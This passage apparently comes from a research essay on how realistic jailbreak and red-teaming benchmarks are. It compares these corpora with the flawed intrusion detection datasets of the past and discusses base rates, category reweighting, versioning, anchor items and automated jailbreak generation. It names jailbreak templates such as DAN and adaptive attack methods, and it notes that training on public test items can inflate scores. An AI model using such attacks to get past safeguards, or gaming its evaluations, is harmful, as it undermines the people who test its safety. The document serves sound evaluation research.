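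These selection effects can be large. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to share. Rates also differed between models on the same website. Users sent flagged messages in 2.3% of the LMSYS conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and in 23% of those with Vicuna-33B. Vicuna-33B's replies were flagged in 95% of the conversations where users sent such messages, so people who wanted these replies may have returned to it. Scripts may also have inflated some counts, since Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts that looked like bulk submissions.

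The ranking of jailbreaks in WildChat can depend on whether a tester counts prompts or users. One template for sexual content appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, while "Do Anything Now" (DAN) appears only 2,337 times but came from 531 users.

A third log, ToxicChat, consists of real queries to an open-source chatbot. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on existing toxicity datasets, mostly from social media, performed poorly on it. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), people labelled toxicity and jailbreaking separately, and merging the two labels causes problems when a model has refused a jailbreak or its reply is missing. A rate from ToxicChat therefore depends on whether it counts toxic messages, attempted jailbreaks or harmful replies, and it covers users of only one chatbot.

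The larger problem is that toxicity differs from misuse. The categories reported for OpenAI's tool in these logs are sexual content, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. A polite request for a phishing email fits none of them. The logs are good evidence that people often ask for sexual content, but they offer almost none about how common fraud or cybercrime is. A message-by-message count also misses a task that an attacker has divided into harmless-looking questions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that people often pursue difficult misuse this way, and that tests made of openly harmful requests don't capture it.

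Building a fraud classifier would not settle the matter either, because false alarms distort estimates of rare misuse. Suppose 0.1% of prompts seek help with fraud, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 1.09% of all prompts, eleven times the true rate. If *q* is the share flagged, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\pi=\frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

But the correction is very sensitive to *f*. If the tester believes that *f* is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the estimate is 0.21%, double the true rate. Reading a random sample by hand is slower but safer. If reviewers found ten such requests in 10,000 random prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

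AI developers have the logs needed to compare test attacks with real ones. Their public misuse reports cover only cases that they detected and chose to publish. These reports can show that a kind of misuse exists and how it works, but they leave out attackers who escaped notice. Readers also can't calculate a rate from the number of cases unless the developer reports how many accounts or conversations it examined.

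### Reweighting the categories

Red-teaming corpora have a very different mix of topics from the flagged parts of the logs:

| Source | Sexual content | Cybercrime | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, flagged user messages | 88.5% | no category | no category |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, flagged conversations | 62% | no category | no category |
| HarmBench, 300 items | no separate category | 22% | 22% |
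| HarmProfile, 80,539 model outputs | 6% | 7% | 6% |

The HarmBench shares come from category counts in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026). *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects harmful outputs in 15 categories, whose shares range from 4% to 12%. All these shares result from decisions about which topics to include and how many items to collect on each, so they don't estimate how often people ask for such things. SORRY-Bench, which *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes as a balanced benchmark, gives each of its 44 topics the same weight. This prevents any topic from dominating, but equal weighting is also a design decision and doesn't estimate how often each topic comes up.

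To see how much the mix matters, let $a_c$ be the ASR in category *c* and $w_c$ the category's weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_w=\sum_c w_c\,a_c$$

If a model's attack success rate is 2% in one category and 20% in another, the equally weighted average is 11%. If 95% of real attacks fall in the first category and 5% in the second, the average weighted by frequency is 2.9%. If those shares are reversed, it is 19.1%.

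Differences between categories can be even larger in practice. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* gives the following results for one version of Mistral-Large:

| HarmBench category | Items | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 26.8% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 43.3% |
| Harassment and bullying | 25 | 4.0% |
| Other harmful requests | 22 | 22.7% |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 12.3% |
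| Misinformation | 65 | 72.3% |
| All items | 300 | 35.0% |

If harassment made up 80% of real attacks and the other categories 4% each, the attack success rate would be 10.3%. If misinformation made up 80% instead, it would be 62.2%. Both mixes are hypothetical, but someone could use them to report either a flattering or an alarming figure for this model from the same 300 answers.

Reweighting can also change which system looks safer. Two other versions of the model answered 14.0% and 20.7% of the requests, but with 80% of the weight on harassment, their scores become 5.7% and 3.8%. This reversal depends on a single answer, because the first version complied with one of the 25 harassment requests and the second with none. Weights based on real use may well be concentrated in a category with few test items, so a corpus needs enough items in every category that a tester might emphasise.

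Larger collections show similar contrasts, most of which a single average would hide. Ma and colleagues scored the harmfulness of models' outputs from 0 to 1. Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 for help with jailbreaks and 0.35 for copyright violations, while GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising content.

The mix of harmless requests in a test also affects the results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports clear and grey-area cases separately. Beam, an open-weight model, complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests and 70.8% of harmless requests in a grey area, or 81.5% overall. These figures imply that about 37% of the harmless requests were grey. If only 5% were, the overall rate would be 86.9%. Even that is probably too low for everyday use, because few people would keep using a chatbot that refused one in eight ordinary requests, and the clearly harmless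 requests in a safety test presumably stay close to sensitive topics.

Reweighting corrects only the proportions between categories. If a corpus's fraud requests are blunter than those of real fraudsters, as the alarming wording in AdvBench suggests they may be, then $a_c$ itself is wrong and no choice of weights will correct it.

### Worst-case tests

A good argument against copying everyday frequencies at all is that a representative test can miss the most dangerous requests. Suppose one prompt in a million seeks serious help with a weapon capable of mass killing. A random sample of 100,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of containing no such request, so a developer could pass the test without learning how its model responds to one. Misuse that is 10,000 times rarer than fraud deserves as much attention if each success does 10,000 times as much harm.

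Attackers who fail with one approach can also try another, so past attack frequencies reflect the defences of the time. Even at an ASR of 2.9%, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 77% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and repetition won't help if a model refuses every version of a request. But a determined attacker studies the refusals and changes the prompt, which works better than repetition. A fixed list of prompts can't adapt in this way, even if it was sampled faithfully from real conversations.

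The right mix of attacks depends on what the test is for. Lincoln Laboratory wanted its evaluation both to measure current performance without bias and to reveal weaknesses that researchers could fix. Measuring performance required realistic traffic and a realistic mix of attacks, while revealing weaknesses mostly required varied and difficult attacks. This is why McHugh could dismiss the false alarm figures and still accept that the systems missed new attacks.

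The same division applies to red-teaming. To estimate how many harmful answers a product gives each month, a developer needs a random sample of its real prompts, including routine ones, and people to judge the answers. Testing whether a determined person can get help with a weapon requires strong attacks that adapt to the system, and the number of attacks need not match how often people have tried to get such help. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists but doesn't give an incident rate, and a low rate of harmful answers in the random sample doesn't show that the system would resist an expert.

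Stratified sampling is a partial compromise between matching real attack frequencies and covering rare attacks. The tester collects extra items from rare categories, then reweights the results to reflect how common each category is. This works for fraud or harassment, where a developer can estimate how common the requests are. For catastrophic misuse, the estimate would be close to a guess, so the results are more useful if they aren't averaged across categories.

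### The realism statement

A corpus doesn't have to be realistic in every respect, but its users need to know where it is and where it isn't. Its maintainers should therefore publish a short realism statement. Here is roughly what one might look like for JailbreakBench:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A chatbot user seeks help with a prohibited request and may add a jailbreak. The user has no accomplices and does not split the task across accounts |
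| Source of prompts | 18% from AdvBench, 27% from TDC and HarmBench, the rest written by the researchers |
| Sampling method | Researchers selected the requests; they did not sample them from real use |
| Matched benign prompts | 100, one on the same topic as each harmful request |
| Claims it cannot support | How often real attacks occur or succeed; precision in a deployed product; false alarm rates on ordinary conversations |

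The threat model should cover what the attacker wants, knows and can do, including how many attempts they can make and whether they see the system's replies. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a missing kind of attack is an oversight or a deliberate limit. The description of the sampling method should give the dates, the service and the rule for including a prompt, even when the prompts are real, because "real user prompts" could mean a random sample from a paid product or the most upvoted jailbreaks on a forum.

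Matched benign prompts show whether a system can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. WildJailbreak contains 82,728 harmful prompts and 78,710 harmless ones written to look like jailbreaks, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). This near-even split makes the two groups easy to compare, but any precision calculated directly from it applies only to a service where about half the prompts are attacks. The statement should include the split and an instruction to report *d* and *f* separately, with the precision at several base rates. A corpus intended for guardrails also needs a second, larger set of ordinary prompts, because testing only on matched prompts overstates how often a guardrail interrupts normal use.

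McHugh suggested establishing how false alarms on artificial data relate to false alarms on natural data. Corpus maintainers could run a few guardrails on their own harmless prompts and on a random sample from a real service, then publish both sets of rates. If one guardrail flags 4% of the corpus's harmless prompts and 0.2% of the real ones, while another flags 4% and 2%, the corpus can't be used to predict false alarms in that service. Users should know that before they choose between the two guardrails.

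## Why criticised datasets stay in use

Publishing a dataset's faults rarely ends its use. By 2003, McHugh had questioned the realism of the DARPA traffic, and Mahoney and Chan had shown that a detector that read a single byte could do well on it. KDD Cup 99 came from the same simulation project, and in 2025 researchers were still publishing results on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of it.

### KDD Cup 99 after its critics

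In *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, a letter to the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets, Brugger (2007) urged all researchers to stop using the dataset. Brugger also wanted websites hosting it to post a warning, and reviewers to mark down or reject any paper whose results came solely from it.

According to Brugger's letter, most people in network security had given up on the DARPA data after Mahoney and Chan's report, and many told him they would reject a paper based on it alone. Data-mining researchers wanted a practical problem on which to demonstrate new methods, and kept using KDD Cup 99. Brugger listed five examples from the previous couple of years, all in respectable peer-reviewed publications.

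Criticism of the DARPA data was hard to deliver because the people most likely to accept it already knew about the problem, and the people who needed it published outside security conferences. Brugger and a colleague tested the data with Snort, a signature-based detector, and concluded that it could still measure detection but not false alarms. Reviewers at security conferences weren't interested, and one wrote that the paper might have had "some value" five years earlier.

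Tavallaee and colleagues released NSL-KDD two years later, but it reused the simulated traffic and so kept the simulation's faults. Even their removal of repeated records is open to dispute. Al Tobi and Duncan (2018), in *KDD 1999 generation faults*, point out that KDD Cup 99 leaves out each connection's start time, addresses and port numbers. Two identical rows may therefore describe separate connections between different machines. KDD Cup 99 also has a separate record for every packet of ICMP, the protocol behind the smurf attack, which produced many identical rows.

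Al Tobi and Duncan found real duplicates when they compared KDD Cup 99 with the DARPA recordings, so NSL-KDD probably removed both real duplicates and separate connections whose rows were identical. Losing the separate connections makes it harder to know how often an attack occurred, but it matters less for testing a detector that uses only the 41 features, because such a detector can't tell identical rows apart.

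### Reasons for choosing an old dataset

Brugger wrote that researchers had kept using the data "for lack of anything better". Engen, Vincent and Phalp (2011) gave the same reason four years later. That reason was fair at the time but is much weaker now. Goldschmidt and Chudá reviewed 89 public datasets, 51 of them from 2020 or later, and suspect that many researchers don't know about the newer ones.

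Convenience has lasted longer as a reason for using criticised datasets. KDD Cup 99 came with its features already calculated, whereas the 1999 DARPA data came only as raw recordings, and Goldschmidt and Chudá note that the raw data never attracted much attention. *IntrusionX* (2025), which proposes a new neural network detector, says NSL-KDD is popular because it is small, easy to obtain and useful for showing how a method handles rare attacks, while newer datasets are large and hard to prepare in a standard way.

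Then there is comparison with earlier papers. A new method's score means little without other scores beside it, so a dataset becomes more useful as more people use it. Suppose a researcher values a dataset at

$$u = q + c\,s$$

where *q* is its quality, *s* is the share of earlier papers that used it, and *c* is how much the researcher cares about comparison. The researcher will prefer the old dataset whenever

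$$c\,(s_{\text{old}}-s_{\text{new}}) > q_{\text{new}}-q_{\text{old}}$$

A better dataset can fail to replace an older one simply because it is new. Releasing many new datasets at once makes this worse, since each gets only a small share of the users. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review of detectors that learn from very few examples, lists 26 datasets. Of these, 16 appear in only one study, so results on them can't be compared with anyone else's.

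A researcher can avoid this problem by testing on both an old dataset and a new one. Many already use several datasets, and studies in the few-shot review used a median of three. The wish for comparison is a good reason to include NSL-KDD, but it does not justify using that dataset alone, a practice Brugger wanted reviewers to penalise.

Comparisons between published results on these datasets are also less sound than they look. Engen and colleagues traced part of the disagreement among results on KDD Cup 99 to differences between the subsets in circulation. Al Tobi and Duncan found a paper that called its data NSL-KDD while citing KDD Cup 99, and another that listed criticisms of KDD Cup 99 but cited sources about DARPA. In 2025, *Adaptive TreeHive* described the NSL-KDD file KDDTest+ as the validation set and KDDTest-21 as the test set. Every record in KDDTest-21 also appears in KDDTest+,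 so anyone who tunes a detector on KDDTest+ has already used the test data.

High scores are probably an incentive too, though few researchers would say so in print. Ahmed, Mostafa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed 125 papers and found that most reported near-perfect accuracy and none tested a detector in a working network. A researcher who moves to a harder dataset has to explain why a new method scores, say, 85% when older ones scored 99%. Reviewers who expect the usual benchmark add to the pressure. Researchers can also cite a dataset's popularity to justify using it. *Adaptive TreeHive* calls NSL-KDD the most popular benchmark for intrusion detection but concedes that it still has various problems.

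### Leading conferences and the wider literature

How often the old datasets appear depends on which papers are surveyed. Goldschmidt and Chudá examined 45 intrusion detection papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. Three used NSL-KDD and one used KDD Cup 99. CIC-IDS2017 was the most popular public dataset, used in about 13 papers (29%).

Literature reviews show that criticised datasets such as NSL-KDD are still widely used. Ahmed and colleagues found that most of the papers they studied still use KDD Cup 99 or NSL-KDD. Parlanti and Catania (2025), in *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed 44 papers on detectors that take account of time and found NSL-KDD among the three most used datasets. Tiwari and Navaneethan (2026), in *A systematic review of DoS and DDoS attack detection in cloud environments*, counted it almost as often as CIC-IDS2017.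 Chizari et al. (2026), in *A Tri Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI Powered Cyber Defense*, place it among a handful of public benchmarks that dominate research.

| Review | Papers | Published | Use of the old datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldschmidt and Chudá | 45, from leading security conferences | 2020–2023 | NSL-KDD in 3, KDD Cup 99 in 1 |
| Parlanti and Catania | 44, from venues in the top half of a journal ranking | 2020–2025 | NSL-KDD among the three most used |
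| Ahmed and colleagues | 125, from three digital libraries | 2022–2025 | KDD Cup 99 or NSL-KDD in most |
| Tiwari and Navaneethan | 120, on denial-of-service attacks | 2012–2026 | NSL-KDD in 17, KDD Cup 99 in 9 |

Goldschmidt and Chudá offer two explanations for their low count. Other surveys often reach back to years when there were few alternatives, and they include venues with less strict reviewing. The first explanation may apply to Tiwari and Navaneethan, whose papers go back to 2012. It can't explain the other two reviews, which cover roughly the same years as Goldschmidt and Chudá's, or later years.

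The remaining explanation is the venue, and its specialism seems to matter more than its general quality. Parlanti and Catania included only papers from fairly well-ranked journals and conferences, and NSL-KDD was still common. Reviewers at a leading security conference are likely to know the history of the DARPA data. Brugger described the same split in 2007. But habits also vary between topics, since NSL-KDD appears only once in the few-shot review.

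The count is low partly because most of the conference papers used data that the researchers had collected themselves, often to study an attack or a network that no public dataset covered. This reduced the use of all public datasets, not only the old and faulty ones. Collecting custom data avoids the faults of a bad public benchmark, but Goldschmidt and Chudá add that researchers mostly kept this data to themselves, so nobody else can repeat their experiments.

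Papers at the leading conferences also used faulty data. Most of those that used CIC-IDS2017 relied on the original version, with its known errors. Some must have been finished before Engelen and colleagues published their correction in 2021, so the count overstates how many researchers ignored the correction. But the count still suggests that knowing about one dataset's faults doesn't make people check the next. Engelen and colleagues complain that the field adopted synthetic datasets immediately, with little research into their quality. Only ten of the 67 attack classes they inspected were free of problems.

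### Rival corrections of CIC-IDS2017

A researcher who does want corrected data has to choose between several versions. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity*, compared five:

- the original CIC-IDS2017
- WTMC-2021, the correction by Engelen and colleagues
- CRiSIS-2022, in which another group removed duplicated traffic and relabelled port scans that everyone had missed
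- NFS-2023-nTE and NFS-2023-TE, which Pekar and Jozsa built from the raw recordings with different software

Goldschmidt and Chudá also list LYCOS-IDS2017 and a further "Improved" version. Even the original comes in two forms, one with extra columns and 288,602 unlabelled rows.

All five versions in the comparison describe the same five days of traffic, but they contain very different numbers of attack flows:

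| Attack | Original | WTMC-2021 | CRiSIS-2022 | NFS-2023-nTE | NFS-2023-TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing file-transfer passwords | 7,938 | 3,973 | 3,973 | 3,992 | 7,963 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 1,742 | 2,727 | 2,732 |
| Bot | 1,966 | 738 | 738 | 738 | 738 |
| Port scans on Thursday | 0 | 0 | 64,185 | 63,957 | 71,262 |
| All attacks on Thursday | 2,216 | 222 | 64,407 | 64,174 | 71,480 |

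In Thursday's traffic, attacks make up 0.06% of the flows in WTMC-2021, not counting flows labelled "Attempted", and 18% in CRiSIS-2022. A detector that catches every port scan and classifies all other traffic correctly would have no false alarms on CRiSIS-2022. On WTMC-2021, which labels the port scans as ordinary traffic, its false alarm rate would be about 18%. If two papers each reported one of these results on "the corrected CIC-IDS2017", a reader would conclude that one detector was far worse than the other.

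The groups also disagree about what counts as an error. Engelen and colleagues changed the flow-building program so that it no longer ends a flow at the first packet marked FIN. Pekar and Jozsa accept that this is closer to the technical standard, but say that commercial tools usually end a flow at the first FIN or RST (reset) packet. Flows in a real network might therefore differ from the repaired flows used to train a detector. Pekar and Jozsa built both NFS-2023-TE, which ends flows early, and NFS-2023-nTE, which doesn't.

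The repair introduced a new fault. The patched program marks a finished flow for removal but keeps adding packets to it for a while, so a few flows ended up with more than 100 FIN or RST packets. In WTMC-2021's Wednesday traffic, 22% of the attack flows have more than two RST packets, compared with 0.8% of the ordinary flows. No flow in the original has more than two. A correction can give detectors a new shortcut, although here the FIN and RST counts were seldom among the features Pekar and Jozsa's classifiers relied on most.

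The effect on scores is harder to interpret. Pekar and Jozsa trained and tested a random forest separately on each of the five versions, and accuracy was high on all of them. They could not confirm the large improvements originally reported for WTMC-2021 and CRiSIS-2022. Results varied far more for Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats every feature as independent. On some versions it caught nearly all the attacks but raised many false alarms.

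Pekar and Jozsa caution that a strong classifier such as the random forest can learn whatever pattern the labels follow, right or wrong, so its high score may hide bad data rather than show that the corrections hardly matter. Their experiment also doesn't show that the versions are interchangeable, because they didn't train a detector on one version and test it on another. In such a test, the Thursday port scans alone would probably make the results diverge.

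### Citations and subsets of AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter report that by early 2026 more than 5,700 papers had cited AdvBench, HarmBench and their main derivatives, such as StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. These citations show that the corpora are influential, but not how many researchers use them. Many researchers will have cited the AdvBench paper for its attack, GCG, and critics cite the corpora too. Counting users would require reading a sample of papers and recording which prompts each one used, as Goldschmidt and Chudá did for network traffic.

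Researchers still use criticised datasets. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* and Li and colleagues all used HarmBench in 2026. This isn't always a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges, so it needed harmful and harmless answers more than it needed realistic requests. Similarly, Brugger thought the DARPA data could still measure detection after its false alarm figures had become worthless.

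The incentives are similar to those in intrusion detection, but cost is a weaker reason to keep an old corpus. Recording and labelling a week of network traffic is expensive, whereas a small team can write a few hundred prompts, as Souly and colleagues did for StrongREJECT. Old corpora probably stay in use mainly because they allow comparison with earlier papers. Requests that are easy to refuse also suit both model developers and jailbreak researchers. A model that refuses nearly all of AdvBench looks safe, and a jailbreak that raises the ASR from 4% to 88% looks more impressive than one that starts from 40%.

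Because new prompts are easy to produce, researchers have tended to respond to criticism of AdvBench by building new corpora. StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench both followed it, though each borrowed some of its prompts. They gave researchers better options, but AdvBench stayed in use, much as KDD Cup 99 did after ISCX 2012 and CIC-IDS2017 were released.

Rival versions of these datasets are also appearing, mostly without their own names. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, but one of the 2026 studies above used 300 items under that name, another used 100, and Golchin and Wetter's experiment used 200. AdvBench has 520 requests, or 207 after Golchin and Wetter removed near-duplicates, and other researchers use a shorter pruned version. The choice of version can change a result considerably. A model that answered only the 24 bomb-making requests in AdvBench would have an ASR of 4.6% on the full set,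 but 0.5% on the 207 if only one of those requests remained. Both figures could truthfully be reported as AdvBench results.

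## Versioning, renewing and withholding test prompts

A tester has to give this year's model and last year's the same test to learn whether the newer one is safer, but needs a new test to learn how it handles current attacks. Intrusion detection researchers face the same conflict. According to Goldschmidt and Chudá, keeping a dataset current requires its makers to periodically repeat nearly every step of creating it, from designing attack scenarios to publishing the data.

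Prompts are easier to replace than network traffic, so maintainers of red-teaming corpora can improve on intrusion detection benchmarks. They can freeze each release, replace it on a schedule, and measure how much harder or easier the replacement is.

### Frozen releases and a public error log

A frozen release has a number, and its contents never change. If someone finds a wrong label in version 2.0, the maintainers correct it in version 2.1 and keep 2.0 available so that others can reproduce earlier results. Old data disappear easily. Goldschmidt and Chudá left dozens of relevant datasets out of their survey because they weren't publicly available. CIC DoS 2017 was unavailable when they wrote, although researchers had used it in papers they reviewed. Jailbreak Chat has also gone offline.

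Each release should also have a content hash, a short string calculated from the files. Changing a single character produces a different string, so two researchers whose hashes match have the same prompts. If every paper reported a hash, readers could tell whether "HarmBench" meant 100, 200, 300 or 510 items. Goehausen and Sousa identify their combined test set of 12,111 samples by hashing the code files that load the 16 source datasets, together with the limit on samples from each. Hashing the prompts themselves is safer, since a source dataset could change while the code stays the same.

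The error log lists every reported fault, with the item, the date, the maintainers' decision and the versions affected. It should include rejected reports, because researchers disagree about what counts as an error. A single log would reduce the need for rival corrections like those of CIC-IDS2017. Goehausen and Sousa search for near-identical prompts that appear in several public datasets with conflicting labels, then have people relabel them. This check would help to fill the log.

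*Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets* (Bönninghausen, Uetz and Henze, 2024) describes CoMIDDS, a working model of shared upkeep in intrusion detection. CoMIDDS, the catalogue that contains FKIE-CAD's entries on DARPA'98 and UNSW-NB15, is a website backed by a public repository. Anyone can propose a correction or a new entry, every release comes with a list of changes, and readers can cite a fixed snapshot. The entry for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has warnings about errors in the dataset's attacks, features and labels on the same page as the download instructions, so researchers see them when they come for the data.

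By 2024 CoMIDDS, a catalogue of intrusion detection datasets, covered 48 of the 126 datasets that Bönninghausen and colleagues had identified. Each entry usually took them a few hours. The catalogue's maintainers can warn about a wrong label but can't correct it, because the datasets are other people's. A similar catalogue for red-teaming would still need the maintainers of each corpus to act on the warnings.

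A version number is useful only if readers know what a change in it means. The number of altered items is a poor guide. If a model gives harmful answers to 5 of 500 prompts, its ASR is 1%, and removing just those five prompts would reduce it to zero. A better rule depends on what happens to old scores:

| Change | New number | Old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2.0 becomes 2.0.1 | Remain valid |
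| Corrected labels, removed items or a new judge | 2.0 becomes 2.1 | Maintainers recalculate them from stored answers |
| New or reworded prompts, or a different limit on answer length | 2.1 becomes 3.0 | Comparable only through anchor items or by rerunning old models |

### Linking two versions with anchor items

Anchor items stay the same across versions of a test so that scores on different versions can be compared. Exam boards use them because few pupils sit the exam in more than one year. A tester can run last year's AI model on this year's prompts if the model is still available, so anchors matter most when the developer has withdrawn it.

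Suppose version 1 has 500 prompts. Version 2 keeps 100 of them as anchors and adds 400 new ones. Model A took version 1 before its developer withdrew it, and model B takes version 2:

| | ASR on the whole version | ASR on the anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, version 1 | 25% | 20% |
| Model B, version 2 | 30% | 10% |

B looks less safe than A on the whole versions. But on the 100 prompts that both models answered, B's ASR is half of A's, which suggests that version 2 is harder. To estimate B's score on version 1, convert each ASR *p* into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*). Then assume that the ratio of B's odds to A's is the same on all of version 1 as on the anchors:

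$$o_B^{\text{version 1}}=o_A^{\text{version 1}}\times\frac{o_B^{\text{anchors}}}{o_A^{\text{anchors}}}=0.333\times\frac{0.111}{0.250}=0.148$$

Odds of 0.148 correspond to an ASR of 0.148/1.148, so B would have scored about 13% on version 1, compared with A's 25%.

Suppose that B's developer trained on the anchors, which had been public since version 1, and that B would otherwise have failed on 20% of them, as A did. The correct linked score is then 25%, and B is no safer than A. If the training affected nothing else, the leak lowers B's ordinary score on version 2 by only two points, from 32% to 30%, because the anchors are a fifth of the test. It lowers the linked score by 12 points, because the calculation attributes B's low ASR on the anchors to a safer model and its higher ASR on the new prompts to a harder test.

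Maintainers should therefore hide at least half of the anchors. If B's odds relative to A's are much lower on the public anchors than on the hidden ones, leakage is a likely cause, and they should link the versions using only the hidden anchors. They should also drop any anchor whose label changes under a new policy, and choose a set of anchors with the same mix of topics as the full test.

Even sound anchors give an imprecise estimate when there are few of them. If we treat the two anchor results as independent and A's score on version 1 as exact, the 95% interval for B's linked score is about 6% to 25%, so we can't quite rule out that A and B are equally safe. Errors also accumulate across versions. If the links are independent and equally precise, the four links between version 1 and version 5 together have twice the standard error of one link. Rerunning a few open-weight models on every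 version is a good way to check the chain.

### Where new prompts come from

Commissioning people to write new prompts takes a lot of organisation. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, bought the prompts for its safety benchmark, AILuminate. It considered more than 25 organisations, invited six to make full proposals and chose three (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). The suppliers wrote prompts in 12 hazard categories, and their contracts prevented them from licensing the same prompts to anyone else.

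The quality checks covered only a small share of the prompts. Fifteen volunteers each judged the realism of 30 to 50 prompts, so they checked at most 750 across four languages, while the English sets alone contain 24,000. Adding local knowledge also took extra work. The main suppliers' Hindi prompts relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture, so MLCommons had Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, work with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 1,000 Hindi prompts in each of two categories.

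Sampling from recent chat logs yields prompts that people really wrote, but misuse is rare in them. If one prompt in 1,000 seeks help with fraud, reviewers must read about a million to find 1,000 examples. A classifier would save most of that work, but the corpus would then lack whatever kinds of fraud the classifier misses. Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to use prompts recorded without users' knowledge, because of privacy and the nature of the prompts. WildChat avoided the consent problem by asking its users first. If logged prompts are used as hidden test items, the company that ran the chatbot will already have them and may have trained on them.

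Generating prompts with a model is probably the cheapest method, but it produced AdvBench's many near-duplicates. It is more useful when maintainers generate far more prompts than they need and have a good rule for choosing among them.

### Jailbreak Distillation

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automated the renewal of jailbreak prompts in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They applied four published attack methods to HarmBench's 200 plain requests, using four small open models, to produce a large pool of jailbreak prompts. They then selected 500 and gave the same set to every model they tested. Repeating the process with newer attacks and models produces a new edition with little human work.

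Attacks that adapt to the model under test are a stronger alternative, but they give each model a different test. In a preliminary study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval increased the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation. Jailbreak Distillation accepts somewhat weaker attacks so that models can be compared fairly, and it needs to run the computationally intensive attacks only once.

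Zhang and colleagues judge a safety benchmark by three criteria:

- Effectiveness is the average ASR across the tested models.
- Separability is the share of pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.
- Diversity has two measures. Coverage is the share of the original requests that appear in the benchmark. Versatility is the share that a model fulfils at least once, averaged across models.

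On ten models that had played no part in building the benchmark, the single-turn results were:

| Benchmark | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 75.6% | 18.4% | 100% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
| Prompts that worked on the most development models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

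The comparison with HarmBench overstates the new method's advantage. HarmBench's score appears to be for plain requests, so much of the difference shows only that jailbreaks work. Random choice from the pool is a fairer baseline, and selection was nearly 29 points more effective.

However, the prompts with the highest ASR separated the models less well than HarmBench did, because a test reveals little about how models differ if nearly all of them fail it or nearly all pass. Taking the best prompts for each request in turn lowers effectiveness by 8.5 points but improves separability and covers every request, which seems worthwhile for a benchmark meant to compare models. Under either rule, Zhang and colleagues kept prompts because they had worked on other models, so the resulting ASR doesn't estimate how often jailbreaks succeed in general.

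For renewal, the most important result is how similar two editions are. Zhang and colleagues generated a second benchmark that shared no prompts with the first. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the two benchmarks ordered 41 of those pairs the same way. Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, is therefore

$$\tau=\frac{41-4}{45}=0.82$$

They also rebuilt the benchmark twice, once without any Llama models in the development group and once without any Gemma models. The reported ASRs of tested models from those families changed by at most 1.6 points, so the benchmark doesn't seem to favour or penalise models related to those used to build it.

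Some of this stability is unsurprising, since both editions started from the same requests and used the same attacks. Jailbreak Distillation replaces the disguises but keeps the underlying requests. If a HarmBench request is unrealistic or a new policy allows it, every later edition will have the same fault until someone replaces the request. The benchmark also lacks harmless prompts, so it can't measure unnecessary refusals.

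JailbreakBench also separates fixed requests from changing attacks. Its 100 harmful behaviours stay the same, while researchers submit new jailbreaks to what Chao and colleagues call an evolving repository. Each entry contains the prompts, the model's responses, the judge's verdicts and details such as how many queries the attack made. In October 2024 the repository held jailbreaks from four sources, including Jailbreak Chat. Chao and colleagues intended it to grow through submissions and planned to adapt the benchmark to new kinds of attack, but they set no timetable. It is unclear whether the repository still receives regular updates. Maintainers could clarify this by showing the dates of the last review and of the newest accepted attack.

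### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

A public release starts to leak as soon as it appears, so some maintainers withhold part of the test. For AILuminate, MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool, each with 12,000 English prompts. Developers can use the practice set to find problems, while MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it to grade systems. Ghosh and colleagues write that a tenth of the practice set is openly available and the rest is available on request, but MLCommons describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public.

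A study from another field illustrates why developers should not have access to the final test. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes attempts to improve the instructions for AI judges of clinical notes. On the 20 consultations used to decide which changes to keep, the judges seemed to improve by five to seven percentage points. On 47 held-out consultations, the two final candidates changed the score by −2.3 and +0.4 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers used the held-out set only once for the final comparison. MLCommons also limits use of its official set by not offering tests on demand.

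In June 2026 MLCommons listed its general safety benchmark as version 1.0 and its jailbreak benchmark as a draft, version 0.5. Published grades can lag behind the models in use. In September 2025 MLCommons' public results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, still listed grades for models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

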